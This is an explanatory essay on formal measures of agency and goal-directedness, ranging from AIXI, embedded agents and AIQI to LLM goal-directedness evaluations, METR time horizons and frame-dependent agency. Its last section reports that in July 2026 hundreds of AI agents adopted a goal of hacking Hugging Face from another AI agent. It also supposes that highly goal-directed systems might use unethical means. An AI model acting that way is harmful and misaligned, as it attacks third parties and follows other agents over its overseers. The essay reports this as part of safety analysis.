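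Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it fails in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 after one action and 0 after the other. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the rewards so far falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture includes this environment, so the probability it assigns to the same rewards never falls below a fixed positive number.

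The failure occurs because joint AIXI's predictions leave out the probability of programs that stop producing output, so they add up to less than 1. If joint AIXI rescales its predictions at every step to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

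The negative result also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The harmful sequence of actions is uncomputable, and joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, might never produce it. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Another repair widens the class of environments. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, even programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. A version of AIXI that uses the oracle belongs to its own class of environments, so it can form correct beliefs about another agent of the same kind. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, which makes this version easier to approximate than AIXI, though it still assumes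 unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the idea to agents that predict both themselves and one another. Each has beliefs about whole universes that contain it, so its own choices can be evidence about what others will do. The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of the same program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs might be as follows, with the first player's listed first:

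| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperating copy gets 5, and the copy gets 0. Classical game theory treats the two choices as independent. Defecting then scores higher whatever the copy does, so both players defect and get 1 each. An agent that predicts both players together knows that its copy will make the same choice. It compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. A simplicity prior supports this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

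The best policy for such a pair therefore depends on whether an agent may treat its own choice as evidence. AIXI's maximal score on the Legg–Hutter measure does not settle this, because the measure excludes environments that contain a second AIXI.

### The best program to put into a universe

AIXI would probably not remain the maximum under a definition designed for embedded agents. Orseau and Ring start from Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which looks for the best program that a given computer can run within its limits of time and memory. Russell's computer is separate from the environment. Orseau and Ring put the program inside the environment, which computes every step of it and can overwrite it:

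$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, which can have at most l bits, and π_t is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step t. The probabilities ρ describe how the world changes, u is the utility function, and γ is the discount. The formula has no separate actions or observations. The only free choice is the initial program, which its programmer chooses before the first step.

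Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders.

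AIXI is not a candidate here because no program computes it. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of up to l bits, so at least one of them is as good as any other. On a separate machine, that program would have an unbounded g of at most about l bits. The best embedded agent would therefore have a finite g, and no policy with infinite g would qualify as an embedded agent.

Allowing uncomputable agents would not restore AIXI's top position in every world. In an intermediate version of the proposal, an ideal device computes the agent, but the environment can read and change the agent's code. Then, for any agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. Some agent may still have the best average, but which one depends on how much weight such environments get.

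One difficulty with the embedded definition is that the highest-scoring system need not look like an agent. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing disturbs it. If that block is the heart and no gliders reach it, the block alone gets the highest possible score by doing nothing. Orseau and Ring want ρ to describe a world like ours, and they admit that we know far too little about it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

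### From universal prediction to language models

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless suggest that training a large network to predict text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, and that good prediction can achieve most of what AIXI does. If so, the current approach to AI might go a long way towards general intelligence.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a network learns from many copies of the box, two thirds of which pay for A and one third for B. Before the first press of A, the network's average loss is 0.92 bits if it gives a payment a probability of 2/3, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 1.21 bits for 0.9. After the first press, its loss is lowest if it is certain, because only one kind of box remains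 possible. Training therefore pushes the network towards the answers that Bayes' rule would give, although nobody has programmed that rule into it.

Levine (2026) gives the general reason in *Math for AI Safety*. A model's average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, so it is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. An unlimited network trained perfectly on data from the Solomonoff prior would therefore become Solomonoff's predictor. But internet text is not a sample from that prior, and real networks and training methods are limited.

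The claim that prediction can replace planning has firmer support. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own actions as well as the environment's responses. It estimates the value of each possible action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as it predicts, then takes the action with the highest value. AIXI searches through all its possible later choices, whereas Self-AIXI searches only over its current action. As its behaviour improves, its predictions of what it can achieve improve too.

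In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) point out that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They prove a similar result without those assumptions for a version that occasionally acts at random. They also introduce AIQI, an agent with no model of the environment. AIQI predicts only the discounted reward that will follow each action, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It cannot check a prediction until enough later rewards have arrived, so it rotates through a set of predictors, each of which waits for a completed total before predicting again.

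Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the margin is 0.1. Their theorem holds if AIQI looks 66 steps ahead, rotates through 104 predictors, distinguishes 1,000 levels of reward and acts at random once in 1,000 steps. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below 1/4 in every computable environment. But like other agents that never stop exploring, AIQI will eventually take a fatal action if one exists.

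The theorem also requires AIQI's predictors to include the correct one for its own behaviour. Reflective oracles can meet this condition, but no one has shown that a trained network does. The steps from AIXI to language models therefore differ in how secure they are:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities give the lowest average loss | Theorem |
| Unlimited training on samples from the Solomonoff prior gives Solomonoff's predictor | True in the limit, with perfect training |
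| An agent can do nearly as well as possible by predicting its own future reward | Theorem, if its predictors include the correct one |
| Training on internet text resembles training on samples from the prior | Analogy |
| Fine-tuning and added software give a language model the planning it lacks | Open question |

Genewein and colleagues describe their arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive" and mention that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

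Even the theorems have little bearing on g, because they concern what an agent earns eventually, whereas g compares expected utility from the start. AIQI's random actions make its expected reward slightly lower than AIXI's. That difference is enough to make AIQI's g finite when the goal is reward, so an agent can be nearly optimal in the long run and still be infinitely far below the maximum of g.

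### Goal-directedness in language models

Nobody can compute g for a language model, and the classifiers of 2024 may have detected only quirks of training. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask a more practical question, which is how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

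where R_π is the model's result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_best is the best result that the model's own abilities allow. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 2.5%. To estimate R_best, Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size as the model's and picks the two blocks that appear tallest.

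With five blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model can measure well enough to reach 17.2 cm but reaches only 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or about 0.68.

Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build the towers despite random disturbances, or to do all of this while measuring the blocks itself. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

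Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Encouragement in the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable trait. But a low score could also mean that a model did not find a way to combine the smaller tasks, or that its training had taught it to keep answers short. In the second case, the model could still be pursuing another goal very consistently. All eight models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

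Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids it could see in full. It made an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

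When the model needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually matter in games.

They then trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The classifiers got about three quarters of the squares right, and were less accurate on walls than on the goal and the model's own position. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model sometimes pursued its goal competently but with an inaccurate map of the grid.

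The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Two of the four moves are often equally good, so some matches must be coincidences. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% compared with 83%). Changing the activity in a single layer at the places where the classifiers had read the map did not change the model's moves, so Arghal and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

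This approach can distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one with mistaken beliefs, which is not possible with a score based on behaviour alone. It does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI has no internal activity to examine.

### Time horizons as a stopgap

Levine suggests that until agency has a mathematical definition, researchers can measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. On a set of software tasks, this horizon rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. It doubled roughly every seven months over the whole period, and faster towards the end.

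The evaluation organisation METR maintains these estimates. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each system's results that relates the probability of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it. The horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Equal ratios on this scale do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

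The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 16 hours could then be anything from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time is more certain, as it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

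The choice of tasks matters as well. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff thought that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

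Of the theoretical measures, the time horizon is closest to Legg–Hutter intelligence, since both reward success across many tasks. METR's tasks are a short list chosen by people, however, and human time replaces program length. Everitt and colleagues try to do the opposite and remove the effect of ability, so a weak model that tries hard can score higher than a strong one that doesn't. AIXI's position on these scales shows how different they are:

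| Measure | Meaning of a high score | AIXI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded g | No short program achieves the goal as well | Infinite |
| Goal-directedness relative to ability | The system uses nearly all the ability it has | 1, like any weaker system that does its best |
| Time horizon | The system completes tasks that take people a long time | Possibly beyond the longest task, once it has learned how the tasks work |

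In the last row, a very high score would mean mainly that the researchers had run out of sufficiently difficult tasks.

### Agency relative to a frame

These disagreements might reflect a deeper problem. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that an observer makes before measuring anything. They start from a definition with four conditions, and argue that each of them requires a choice:

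- An agent has a boundary. A person with a stick might or might not include the stick.
- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether a system qualifies can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- An agent has a goal. A thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and some further principle has to decide whether this goal is meaningful.
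- An agent adapts. A policy responds to what it observes, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same response to the same history.

Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The argument is most convincing about boundaries. Suppose AIXI sends its choices to a relay that presses the buttons. If we draw the boundary around both, the system has infinite g. If we draw it around the relay alone, AIXI's signals are observations, the policy is "press whatever the signal indicates", and g is at most a few bits. Both descriptions of the relay's behaviour are correct. An observer of a language model can likewise draw the boundary around the network alone, around the network and the software that lets it use tools, or around a whole group of models working together.

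Some frames are still better than others. Kosoy's g removes part of the dependence on a frame by searching over all goals and priors, and Dennett's criterion of usefulness can rule out many frames. Experiments can also help. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. A system that still reached its target after many such changes would be adaptive in a stronger sense, though an observer would have to decide which changes to try.

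A maximum can therefore exist within one frame without carrying over to another. AIXI's infinite g depends on a fixed boundary between agent and environment, but in Orseau and Ring's worlds that boundary can disappear once the program starts to run.

### High agency and danger

Even with an agreed frame, a high score would not show that a system is dangerous, because it does not specify the system's goal. Levine makes the same point about a drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Danger also depends on the system's beliefs. A drone with a harmless goal will set the pizza down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

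A low score does not guarantee safety either. A program that deletes every file it can reach may be only a few lines long, so its g is low, but it can do great damage. Conversely, AIXI with a dogmatic prior has infinite g but may be harmless.

Goal-directedness is still relevant to safety. Everitt and colleagues think an AI system would use unethical means to pursue a long-term goal only if it were too goal-directed. Many ethical rules limit how far anyone should go for a goal, such as the rule against committing fraud to make money. Developers could use a measure of goal-directedness to identify a system that is unusually persistent in its tasks, but they would also need to know what tasks it might adopt. In July 2026, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after getting it from another AI agent rather than a person.
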